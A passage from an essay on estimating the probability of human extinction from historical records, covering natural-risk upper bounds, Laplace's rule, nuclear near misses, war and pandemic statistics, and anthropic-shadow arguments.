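Humanity's survival is the longest record to draw on. *Homo sapiens* has lived with asteroids, supervolcanoes and diseases for at least 200,000 years without going extinct. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record to estimate how high the natural risk could plausibly be. Unlike assessments of individual natural hazards, their method also covers hazards that nobody has discovered.

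### Natural hazards

Suppose that the risk of extinction is the same every year, and call the yearly rate μ. The probability of surviving for t years is then

P(survival for t years) = e^(−μt)

If the annual extinction rate μ were 1 in 10,000, the chance of humanity lasting 200,000 years would be e⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 500 million. A lower rate is much more plausible, although our ancestors might have been that lucky. The likelihood of any rate μ, meaning the probability that we would have survived this long if that rate were true, is e^(−200,000μ).

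Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose a cut-off of one in a million for the likelihood and solved for μ. At that cut-off μt is 13.8, so μ is 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000 a year. They also tried a cut-off of one in ten, and a longer record starting with the emergence of the genus *Homo* about 2 million years ago.

| Record | Likelihood cut-off | Upper bound per year | Upper bound per century |
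|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 0.7% |
| 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 10 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 million years of *Homo* | 1 in 10 | 1 in 870,000 | 0.01% |

These rates are upper limits, and the true rate could be far below them. A likelihood of one in ten means that our survival is ten times more probable if the natural risk is close to zero than if it is at the upper limit, so the odds should shift towards a tiny risk by a factor of ten. It doesn't mean that there is a 10 per cent chance that the rate is as high as the limit.

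Other species provide a useful check on these bounds, because only survivors can look back on a record of survival and ours may therefore be misleading. The highest estimate the paper cites for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for a single species. This is slightly above the tightest of the three bounds and far below the other two. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median duration for species of hominins, the human branch of the ape family, is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record.

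The frequencies of known natural disasters are also consistent with a low risk of human extinction from natural causes. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years. Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material may be much more common, with one estimate of once every 17,000 years, but people survived the largest eruption of the past 2 million years.

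According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, the risk researcher Seth Baum objects that the estimate leaves out how these old threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. A solar storm that hunter-gatherers would have seen only as a bright aurora could knock out power grids today. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept part of this objection, noting that a military might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate, and that modern travel could spread a disease that would once have killed only a local population. Even so, given the bounds, natural disease could pose a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each year only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times more dangerous, or 870 times on the tightest bound.

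Baum's objection applies more strongly to the collapse of civilisation than to extinction. Farming societies are only about 10,000 years old. Applying the one-in-ten cut-off to 10,000 years without a worldwide collapse gives an upper bound of about 2.3 per cent a century, twenty times the equivalent bound for extinction. Anyone estimating the probability of existential catastrophe, rather than of extinction alone, therefore can't use the figures in the table directly.

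### Survival since 1945

These bounds don't apply to dangers that our ancestors didn't face. Humanity has survived 81 years with nuclear weapons. With the one-in-ten cut-off, that record rules out only extinction rates above 2.8 per cent a year, and a rate of 2.8 per cent would mean a 94 per cent chance of extinction within a century.

The record since 1945 is too short to help much in choosing between the rates that people argue about. If the risk had been 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent a century, humanity would still have had a 92 per cent chance of surviving to the present. The likelihood ratio between that hypothesis and no risk is therefore 0.92, so our survival should barely change anyone's estimate of the risk. The relevant record is even shorter for engineered pathogens and advanced AI.

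Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nevertheless think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They take President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war in 1962 was at least one in three, and assume that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. The risk that year would then have been about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound on natural risk. They admit that this estimate relies far more on speculation than the bound does.

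### Laplace's rule and the reference-class problem

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning a record like this into a probability. If an event has occurred S times in T trials, the chance that it occurs in the next trial is

(S + 1)/(T + 2)

Laplace's rule starts by assuming that every possible value of the underlying chance is equally likely, then updates on the record. If the event has never occurred in N trials, the chance that it occurs at least once in the next t trials is t/(N + t + 1).

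If each year since 1945 is a trial in which humanity could have gone extinct, there have been 81 trials and 74 remain until 2100, so Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of extinction by then of 74/156, or 47 per cent. If each century of *Homo sapiens* is a trial instead, there have been about 2,000 trials, and the probability of extinction in the next century is 1/2,002, or 0.05 per cent. The first estimate is more than 900 times the second, although both use the same rule and the same fact, that humans still exist.

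The reference class problem arises when an event can be classified in several ways and its probability depends on which classification is chosen. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of it affect all the main interpretations of probability, including the subjective one, and not just the frequency interpretation, with which philosophers usually associate it. Treating estimates of existential risk as degrees of belief therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

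If we estimate the risk from the number of centuries humanity has survived, we assume that this century resembles the other 2,000, when nobody had nuclear weapons, gene synthesis or AI. Counting years from 1945 instead means assuming that the first 200,000 years are irrelevant and that extinction had a 50% chance of happening in the first year counted.

That last assumption comes from Laplace's formula, which always gives 1/2 when there have been no trials. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the formula would have implied a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first year after two countries had the bomb, and a 50 per cent chance that the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, would collapse in its first year. The rule also gives the same 47 per cent probability to extinction by nuclear war, by engineered disease and by AI. These probabilities add up to more than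 140 per cent, which is impossible because only one of the three can cause humanity's extinction.

The remedy that *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* proposes is to change the yearly probability from 1/(N + 2) to 1/(N + M + 2), and to choose M so that the figure for the first year is sensible. For nuclear war, one might look at how often the two most powerful countries have historically gone to war. Here is what the change does to the 47 per cent, for some illustrative starting points:

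| Chance of extinction in the first year | Chance by 2100, after 81 years of survival |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 29% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% |

The result at the bottom of the table depends almost entirely on the starting figure, because 81 years of experience is too little to change it much.

Laplace's rule has another, less important flaw, which is that its answer depends on how time is divided into trials. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquakes for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. Her assistant treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or about 52 per cent. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that avoids this problem, in which the chance of another t years without an event,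 after T years without one, is 1/(1 + t/T). With 81 years behind us and 74 to go, this gives a 48 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, so the division into trials doesn't explain why the original figure was so high. They warn that their version, like Laplace's, works badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is short.

One could also average over several starting dates, giving more weight to those that better predicted the record. Suppose a reader starts with equal weight on the 1945 version and the 200,000-year version. The 1945 version implied only a 1 in 82 chance of surviving the next 81 years, while the other made survival almost certain. Bayes's rule therefore cuts the weight on the 1945 version to about 1 per cent, and the average probability of extinction by 2100 is 0.6 per cent. This is less reassuring than it looks, because the 1945 version loses its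 weight mainly through Laplace's absurdly high starting figure. If the reader replaces it with the hypothesis that new technology brought a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the new hypothesis keeps nearly all its weight, and the average is about 3 per cent.

### Near misses

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Stanford professor Martin Hellman tries to learn more from a record with no disasters. He compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss, where heads is a disaster and every toss so far has come up tails. If the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before falling, heads is more likely than the run of tails suggests.

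His model is the Concorde. No one had died in a Concorde crash until July 2000, when a tyre hit debris on the runway and burst, rupturing a fuel tank. The leaking fuel caught fire and the plane crashed. Concorde tyres had been failing between ten and a hundred times as often as those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the Concorde failures had led to a punctured fuel tank. Someone who studied these tyre failures and punctures might have grounded the fleet before the accident, even though there were no earlier crashes to count.

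There have also been incidents that went part of the way towards nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one member of the crew, the captain ordered the torpedo armed and another officer talked him out of using it. Hellman thinks that, if this account is right, 25 per cent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the torpedo would have been used. American planners were also considering an invasion of Cuba, unaware that the Soviet troops there had battlefield nuclear weapons to repel it.

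Such stories are hard to turn into a probability. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, compiled 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war and sorted the possible routes to war into 14 scenarios, but they declined to calculate a total because experts disagree about how close the incidents came. They also cite another account of the submarine incident, in which the crew never came close to firing. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* concludes that the world has been lucky and that individuals have prevented disaster several times, often by disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, reviews the close calls and rejects the idea that luck saved us. Kennedy and his advisers also disagreed about the risk in 1962. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1 in 100, far below the president's own figure.

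Airlines and anaesthetists learn a great deal from near misses. In a chapter on nuclear close calls, Bennett explains that both fields have many incidents to study and rarely have to deal with people who intend harm. Nuclear crises, by contrast, are rare, and some of the people involved may be threatening war on purpose.

In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman 2020), Hellman estimates the risk of full-scale nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year by ruling out the orders of magnitude above and below. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of getting through sixty years without a war would have been less than 1 in 500. He thinks 0.1 per cent is too low because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before they failed. This leaves the middle order of magnitude, roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent.

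The argument against an annual risk of 10 per cent is good, but the one against 0.1 per cent relies on intuition. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of sixty peaceful years would have been 94 per cent, so the record gives no reason to exclude that figure. The case for excluding it has to rest on the near misses, which support it only for someone who already thinks they came very close to war. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* draws on history, experts and forecasters and puts the risk for those two countries at around 0.38 per cent a year, towards the bottom of Hellman's range. If the annual risk stayed at 0.38 per cent until 2100, the cumulative risk would be about 25 per cent; at 1 per cent a year, it would be about 52 per cent.

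These are probabilities of nuclear war, which is only the first step towards extinction or permanent collapse, and near misses are evidence only about that step. Hellman's estimate of 1 per cent a year is consistent with Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 for existential catastrophe from nuclear war over a century if about one such war in 630 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

### The sizes of past wars and epidemics

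Wars and epidemics have happened often enough that researchers can estimate how quickly they become rarer as they get larger, then extend the trend to larger events. Researchers often describe the largest wars with a power law, in which the chance that a war kills at least x people is proportional to x^(−α). The larger α is, the faster this chance falls as x grows. *Can a war cause human extinction* discusses one such estimate, based on the work of the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, of a 1 per cent chance that a war will cause human extinction over 77 years.

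No war in the data came close to causing extinction. According to the figures used in *Can a war cause human extinction*, the Second World War killed 17.8 million combatants, or 0.78 per cent of the people alive in 1939. Civilian deaths were much higher, but the world's population still grew by nearly 5 per cent during the war. Going from 0.78 to 100 per cent means extending the curve by a factor of 128. To illustrate, if α is 0.5, about 9 per cent of wars at least as large as the Second World War would kill everyone, compared with 0.8 per cent if α is 1 and 0.006 per cent if α is 2. A small error in fitting the curve therefore produces a much larger error in the estimate.

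The choice of data can also mislead. One objection in the discussion of the same post is that analysts should not treat each year as a separate draw, because major wars last several years and bad years tend to follow one another. A statistical fit also cannot show how a war would kill the people on remote islands or in countries that took no part. Anyone who extrapolates a power law to extinction is assuming that whatever makes some wars a hundred times deadlier than others will continue to operate until nobody is left.

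Epidemics have come closer. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite estimates that the 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, and that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90 per cent of the indigenous people of the Americas. The American case shows that disease can be far more destructive than it was in 1918 when a population has no immunity, though there too people survived. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

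The record of smaller disasters is good enough to be useful. Sevilla and Erdil mention a list with three pandemics that each killed more than 3 per cent of humanity, starting with the Antonine Plague in the second century. If that plague began in about 165, their formula for repeated events gives an 11 per cent chance of at least one more by 2100. That is a sensible starting point for natural pandemics of that size, before adjusting for modern medicine and air travel. It doesn't apply to a pathogen designed to be worse than anything in nature, because all the diseases on the list evolved naturally.

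### Inventions from an urn

Bostrom treats inventions, rather than years or wars, as the trials. He pictures possible inventions as balls in an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, but people keep drawing, and nobody knows how to put a ball back.

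One of his examples is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of ordinary materials. In reality a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which is expensive and hard to produce, but physicists couldn't be sure of this until they had worked it out. On this view, it was partly luck that bombs turned out to be hard to make.

Laplace's rule runs into the same difficulty as before, even though it seems well suited to urns. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that humanity has drawn 1,000 important inventions and will draw another 100 this century. The chance of at least one black ball is 100/1,101, or 9 per cent. But perhaps zips and refrigerators should not count, and only ten inventions so far have been powerful enough to be candidates. If three more come this century, the chance is 3/14, or 21 per cent.

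People also don't draw from the urn at random. Easier inventions tend to come first and more powerful ones later, so a long run of white balls may be poor evidence about what is left. But inventors can sometimes recognise a dangerous technology before they create it, as the biologists did when they called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria. The urn helps explain why unknown technologies belong in a list of hazards, but we can't use it to estimate the risk they pose.

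### Failed predictions of doom

People have long predicted the end of the world, and they have always been wrong. Some of these predictions came from serious people. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) reports that at the start of the nuclear age, many feared that nuclear war would soon destroy the world unless nuclear weapons were banned or put under international control. There has been no nuclear attack since 1945. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe half a century of warnings that population growth might cause civilisation to collapse, but researchers increasingly expect the population to peak and begin to fall this century.

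These failed predictions are strong evidence against anyone who is nearly certain of disaster by a particular date. If ten independent forecasters each gave a 90 per cent chance of disaster within their lifetimes, and none occurred, their method was almost certainly bad. The failed predictions are much weaker evidence against someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent a century, because that person expects most centuries to pass without disaster.

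It is also unclear which predictions belong in the class. A prophecy based on scripture and a calculation about soot in the upper atmosphere are both "predictions of doom", but the failure of the prophecy is hardly evidence about the soot. A warning can also turn out false because it prompted people to act. Almost any failed forecast could be excused this way, so each case needs evidence that people acted and that their actions made a difference. The failed predictions are still a reason to distrust confident stories about how everything will soon end, and to lower an estimate that rests mainly on such a story.

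### Is this century special?

In *Are we living at the hinge of history* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill starts from a more general base rate. He examines the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. By influence he means how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources now. A high and preventable risk of extinction would be one reason to believe the claim, since a vast future would depend on what we did about that risk.

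MacAskill argues that we should start by reasoning as if we were random members of the whole population, past and future. If Scotland has 5.4 million people, the prior probability that a given Scot is among the hundred funniest is 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior probability that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion people to come, it is still just 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 1 in 10 would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 10 million. He reckons that a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance gives a ratio of about 3, and that the case for our special importance consists of informal arguments.

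Evidence can overcome a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet a glance at the cards is enough to make you believe it. MacAskill replies that seeming to live at the most important time in history is more like finding the pack in perfect order, which would make you suspect that nobody had shuffled it. He thinks it more likely that our reasoning has gone wrong than that we really live at such a time.

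Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's definition of the hinge of history guarantees that trillions of people will live after us. People who think this is a critical time usually think so because humanity might not survive it. But on MacAskill's definition, anyone who knew that we lived at the hinge of history would have no reason to worry about extinction this century.

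Mogensen then redoes the calculation with the size of the future left uncertain. Let N be the number of people to come, in millions, including those now alive. The prior probability of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over all the possibilities, which is not the same as 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation, which he puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. That possibility alone contributes

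0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 0.000013

or about 1 in 77,000. This is some thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion, even though the average future population may still be astronomical.

The reply is convincing, and it also shows why the argument can't do much to settle the size of the risk. The prior depends on the 10 per cent chance of extinction that Mogensen puts into the calculation, so a reader who doesn't know what figure to use can't learn it from the prior. MacAskill's argument is more of a problem for people who hold that the danger is high now and will soon fall to almost nothing for millions of years. That claim about how long the danger lasts needs a separate defence.

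His suspicion about our reasoning is still useful. Events in our own time are vivid, and people who want others to take extinction seriously have a motive to overstate the risk. More than two thousand years ago the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". If intelligent people in most periods would have said something similar, our own sense of living at a turning point is nearly worthless as evidence. But no ruler in Li Si's time could have killed more than a small fraction of humanity, whereas the leaders of nuclear-armed states can now kill billions of people.

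## Whether our own survival distorts the record

If an asteroid had wiped out our ancestors, nobody would be here to study the record. Anyone who looks back on the history of their own species will therefore find that it survived, whether the danger was small or the species was lucky. This might undermine the upper bounds on the risk of natural extinction, which are based on 200,000 years of human survival.

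Bostrom's 2002 warning about observation selection effects rests on this point. In a footnote, he adds the condition that there must be enough Earth-like planets to make it very likely that intelligent observers evolve on at least some of them.

He was unsure how far the argument goes. He wrote that if natural disasters often sterilised planets, we should not expect to find ourselves on a sterilised planet, but perhaps we should expect to be "more primitive humans than we are". Settling this would require a theory of which observers to compare ourselves with, and he thought nobody had one. Much of the later dispute depends on the same question.

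### Evidence from the age of the Earth

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for evidence free of this bias. They began with objects whose destruction would not have killed us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. But this evidence can't rule out frequent vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see such a bubble coming, so every observer sees an intact sky.

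For vacuum decay they used the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Habitable planets had been forming for billions of years by then. If sterilising events are frequent, few regions of space stay intact for long, so nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. If the events are rare, many observers live on later planets like ours. The chance that a region is still intact after t billion years is e^(−t/τ), where τ is the average time until a sterilising event. The share of observers whose planet formed at time t is therefore proportional to

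(rate of habitable planet formation at time t) × e^(−t/τ)

Nobody knows how long observers usually take to evolve after their planet forms, but that time drops out of the calculation. If τ were 1 billion years, a planet that formed as late as the Earth would be about 60 times less likely to survive until observers evolved than one that formed 4.1 billion years earlier.

Tegmark and Bostrom used an estimate of planet formation rates from simulations to rule out an average time between sterilising events, τ, of less than 2.5 billion years at 95 per cent confidence and less than 1.1 billion years at 99.9 per cent. These limits apply only to disasters that permanently sterilise a planet and whose frequency doesn't depend on human activity. Tegmark and Bostrom say explicitly that they don't cover nuclear war, engineered microbes or nanotechnology.

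### A record that is 5.5 times too low

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom tried to estimate the size of the bias in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). They use the title phrase for catastrophes that we could not find in our past because they would have prevented our existence.

In their simplest model, there is a probability P of 0.5 that a supervolcano erupts during a given million years, and a probability Q of 0.1 that humans survive if it does. Imagine a thousand planets like this. On 500 of them there is no eruption and everyone survives. On the other 500 there is an eruption, and people survive on only 50. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50 have an eruption in their past, or 1 in 11. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high as this. In general,

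frequency that survivors see = PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

The gap widens as eruptions become deadlier. When Q is zero, people who are alive never find an eruption in their past, however common eruptions are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to kill everyone we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

They expected the bias to affect estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and giant solar flares, to the extent that those estimates rely on traces found on Earth. Astronomers can also observe stars exploding in other galaxies, and that evidence doesn't depend on our survival. As a possible illustration of the shadow, the paper plots known impact craters by size and age. The plot has no large, recent craters. If an asteroid 100 kilometres across had hit within the last million years, we wouldn't be here to find its crater. But large,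 recent craters would also be missing if such impacts were rare, so we can't tell from the plot which explanation is right.

### How long observers take to appear

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether this kind of bias could undermine their own bounds. They assumed that early *Homo sapiens* had to pass some further step, such as developing language, writing or science, before anyone could study the record. They then calculated how strongly 200,000 years of survival counts against a high extinction rate if one takes it for granted that humans passed that step. They did this for four assumptions about its timing:

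| Model | When humans become observers | Effect on the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | By chance, equally likely every year | Less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 | By chance, more likely as time passes | Small, unless the chance rises very steeply |
| 3 | After several chance steps in sequence | Small, unless there are many steps |
| 4 | After a fixed time | Severe, if the fixed time is close to 200,000 years |

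The bias in the first model stays small even if observers would normally take 20 billion years to appear. When extinction is frequent, the few populations that produce observers do so unusually fast. Suppose that humans typically die out after 1,000 years and would typically need a million years to become observers. Those who become observers will have taken about 1,000 years on average. A population with a 200,000-year history can therefore still rule out a high extinction rate.

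If becoming an observer always takes 200,000 years, no observer can exist earlier than that. All observers therefore see at least 200,000 years of survival, so they can't learn anything about the extinction rate from having survived that long.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find it implausible that science needed a fixed time to develop. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, we would have had a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving this long. Anyone who explains our survival by a fixed time must also hold that science was even less likely to develop within the first ten thousand years, which is an extremely confident claim about history. The archaeological evidence also suggests that the timing could vary. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, while similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

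If our ancestors had survived mainly by luck, we might also expect to find signs that they nearly died out. The best candidate is the eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago. Ćirković and colleagues describe it as perhaps the only existential catastrophe that almost happened, because it may have cut the human population to about 1,000. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite evidence that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and that most species of great ape did not have a population crash at the time.

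### Thomas's reply

According to Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, there is no bias to correct in the first place. His argument has three steps:

1. The fact that life has survived so long is evidence that potentially deadly events are rare.
2. Once we take survival for granted, the frequency of such events in the record is evidence that the true rate is higher than that frequency.
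3. The two effects cancel, so the best estimate is close to the frequency in the record.

He thinks that earlier writers concentrated on the second step and neglected the first.

A numerical example shows how the cancellation works. Suppose life has lasted through eleven periods, with an eruption in only one of them, and the chance of surviving an eruption is 0.1, as before. We can compare two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption in each period, 1/2 and 1/11.

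| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

Taken together, the second row and life's survival through all eleven periods favour a chance of 1/11 over 1/2 by 72 to 1. If the chance were 1/2, life would have had only about a 1 in 700 chance of lasting that long. The factor of 5.5 is based on the second row alone, which suggests a chance of 1/2.

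So Ćirković and colleagues are right that if the true chance is 1/2, survivors will on average see a frequency of 1 in 11. But people who see 1 in 11 can't conclude from that alone that the true chance is 1/2, because they also have to consider how likely they were to be there under each hypothesis. Thomas compares the mistake to ignoring the base rate in a medical test. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 999 in 1,000 patients with certain symptoms have a disease, and the test misses 1 per cent of cases and never gives a false alarm, a patient who tests negative still has about a 91 per cent chance of having the disease.

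### The dog and the Martian

Thomas supports this with a series of cases, starting with one where nobody's survival is at stake. Jacob flips a coin many times to estimate its bias. His dog Gemma has a known chance of barking each time she sees heads, but this time she never barks. On its own, her silence would be evidence of few heads, but Jacob has counted them. If the chance that she stays quiet at each head is q, the chance that she stays quiet through three heads is q³, whatever the coin's bias. Her silence therefore gives him no further information about the bias, and he should estimate it from the frequency of heads as usual.

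In this analogy, an eruption corresponds to heads, and a fatal eruption to a bark. One objection is that Jacob would still have been there if the dog had barked, whereas we would not be here after a fatal eruption.

In the next case, Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and studies Earth's history. She might have found that an eruption had ended all life there. Instead she finds that people are still alive and that eruptions have occurred with a certain frequency. Thomas argues that she should reason about eruptions as Jacob reasons about his coin.

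Jack lives on Earth and knows everything Jill knows about its history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. On their shared evidence alone, each is equally likely to be Jack or Jill, whatever the eruption rate is. Learning that he is Jack therefore gives him no evidence about the rate, and he should give the same estimate as Jill. Jack could never have found a fatal eruption in his own past, but Thomas holds that a belief should depend on the evidence one has rather than on what one could have observed.

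Ordinary survivorship bias is still real. In another of his examples, David seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns almost nothing about the diet from this, because he would have found some centenarians even if it were unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have had good evidence for it. Under Bostrom's condition that there are many planets, our position looks more like that of the centenarians David sought out, since somebody would be alive somewhere in any case.

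Thomas also applies his argument to the other two papers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat the fact that humans became observers as background and ask what the length of the record adds. But reaching that stage required surviving, so it is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Using all the evidence, the probability of what we see if the extinction rate is μ is

(chance of becoming observers by now, given survival) × e^(−μt)

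The first factor doesn't depend on μ, so it doesn't affect the comparison between rates. The original bounds then hold in all four models, including the one with a fixed waiting time. For vacuum decay, the fact that nothing has destroyed our region in 13.7 billion years gives an average time of at least 4.5 billion years, compared with the 2.5 billion that Tegmark and Bostrom obtained without using that fact.

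### Learning who one is

Thomas expects people to dispute the step from Jacob to Jill, because a fatal eruption affects how many people ever live and Jacob's coin doesn't.

To see why this might matter, imagine that Jacob has forgotten who he is. He knows that a fair coin decided whether the world contains 10 people or 100, and that he is one of them. Learning that he is Jacob would favour the smaller world by ten to one, because he had a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob there and a 1 in 100 chance in the larger one. So he can give heads a probability of one half before or after he learns his name, but not both.

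Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to the known chances when they are in a normal state of knowledge, which includes knowing who they are. He considers total amnesia a strange case, and thinks that what someone should believe in that state shouldn't govern ordinary reasoning about coins. Someone who instead matches the chances before learning who he is will afterwards favour worlds with fewer people, and so a higher rate of fatal eruptions, unless he also counts his own existence as evidence for worlds with more people. This shift is a form of the doomsday argument. It would apply to Jill on Mars as well as to Jack, so it doesn't depend on Jack being unable to observe fatal eruptions.

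*Against Anthropic Shadow* reached a similar conclusion before Thomas. It finds that the original argument works only with two extra assumptions: that there are very many inhabited planets, and that we should compare ourselves only with observers at the same point in history as us. On those assumptions there will always be some observers at our stage, so our being at that stage is no evidence about the danger. If we also compare ourselves with people who lived earlier, our survival becomes informative again, because a high extinction rate would mean that most people lived early. This is Bostrom's point about more primitive humans. "The same point" is also hard to define when the comparison includes aliens. It could be 4.5 billion years after a planet forms, or 100,000 years after its inhabitants acquire language.

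The most recent treatment, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, gives some support to each side. They ask what a person called Alice can learn about life in the universe purely from the fact that she exists. If there are N suitable planets and each has a chance x of producing observers, the chance that observers exist somewhere is

1 − (1 − x)^N

With a million planets, this is about 63 per cent if x is one in a million, and more than 99.99 per cent if x is one in 100,000. Alice's existence is therefore evidence against values of x far below one in a million, but it barely helps to distinguish between higher values. This supports Bostrom's original idea that somebody's existence is unsurprising in a large enough universe.

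But Brewer and colleagues also argue that the group we compare ourselves with must be at least as large as the question requires, and that a smaller group gives wrong answers. If the question is how long human populations last, it seems natural to include people at every stage of a population's history. That would rule out the narrow comparison that the anthropic shadow depends on.

The shadow is therefore more plausible for the billions of years before there were any observers than for the 200,000 years of *Homo sapiens*, because a person could have been born 150,000 years ago but not when the Earth had only bacteria. Even someone who rejects Thomas's premise has little reason to loosen the bounds on natural extinction by more than a factor of two, unless they believe science could hardly have arisen any earlier than it did.

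### Surviving the Cold War

Some people apply the same reasoning to nuclear weapons. If a nuclear war had killed everyone in the 1960s, nobody would be here to discuss it, so on this view our survival is no evidence that the risk was low.

A version of Russian roulette in *Against Anthropic Shadow* shows why survival can be evidence about risk. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive, which is strong evidence that you picked the safer gun, so it is better to keep it for a second round. Players who keep the same gun have about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, while players who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once. Jonas Moss, a commenter, initially defended the view that a survivor learns nothing about the guns, which would imply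 that it makes no difference which one you use next.

*Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* works through a Cold War example with invented numbers. Suppose the Cold War had either a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction, and the two were equally likely at the start. The chance of surviving was then 1 per cent or 90 per cent, so our survival favours the lower risk by 90 to 1. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were randomly chosen from all actual observers of our kind. Under the self-indication assumption, we treat our existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Both assumptions give the same answer here because every world in which people outlive the Cold War has the same population in this example.

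Surviving the Cold War is evidence that the risk of extinction was low, but it hardly helps us choose between the levels of risk that people seriously propose. Survival is only 1.1 times as likely if the risk was 1 per cent as it is if the risk was 10 per cent (0.99/0.90).

The absence of nuclear war is separate evidence, and the anthropic shadow hardly applies to it because most nuclear wars would leave many survivors. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* credits Michael Vassar with the observation that if such wars were common, most observers would probably live after one, and we would expect to find traces of it. Even under the model of Ćirković and colleagues, the correction would be small. If a war left 3 billion of 8 billion people alive, and we treat that share as the chance of survival, the frequency in the record could be too low by a factor of at most 8/3, or about 2.7.

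We can learn more from the absence of nuclear war if there were many dangerous crises than if there were few. Surviving one crisis like that of 1962 favours Bundy's estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of war over the low end of Kennedy's range, 1 in 3, by a ratio of only about 1.5. Surviving five equally dangerous and independent crises would favour it by a ratio of about 7. A long list of near misses therefore shows that crises were frequent, but it is also some evidence that each was less likely to end in war than it seemed at the time.

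For engineered pathogens and advanced AI, there is hardly any record for the shadow to distort.

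## Arguments from our place in history and the absence of aliens

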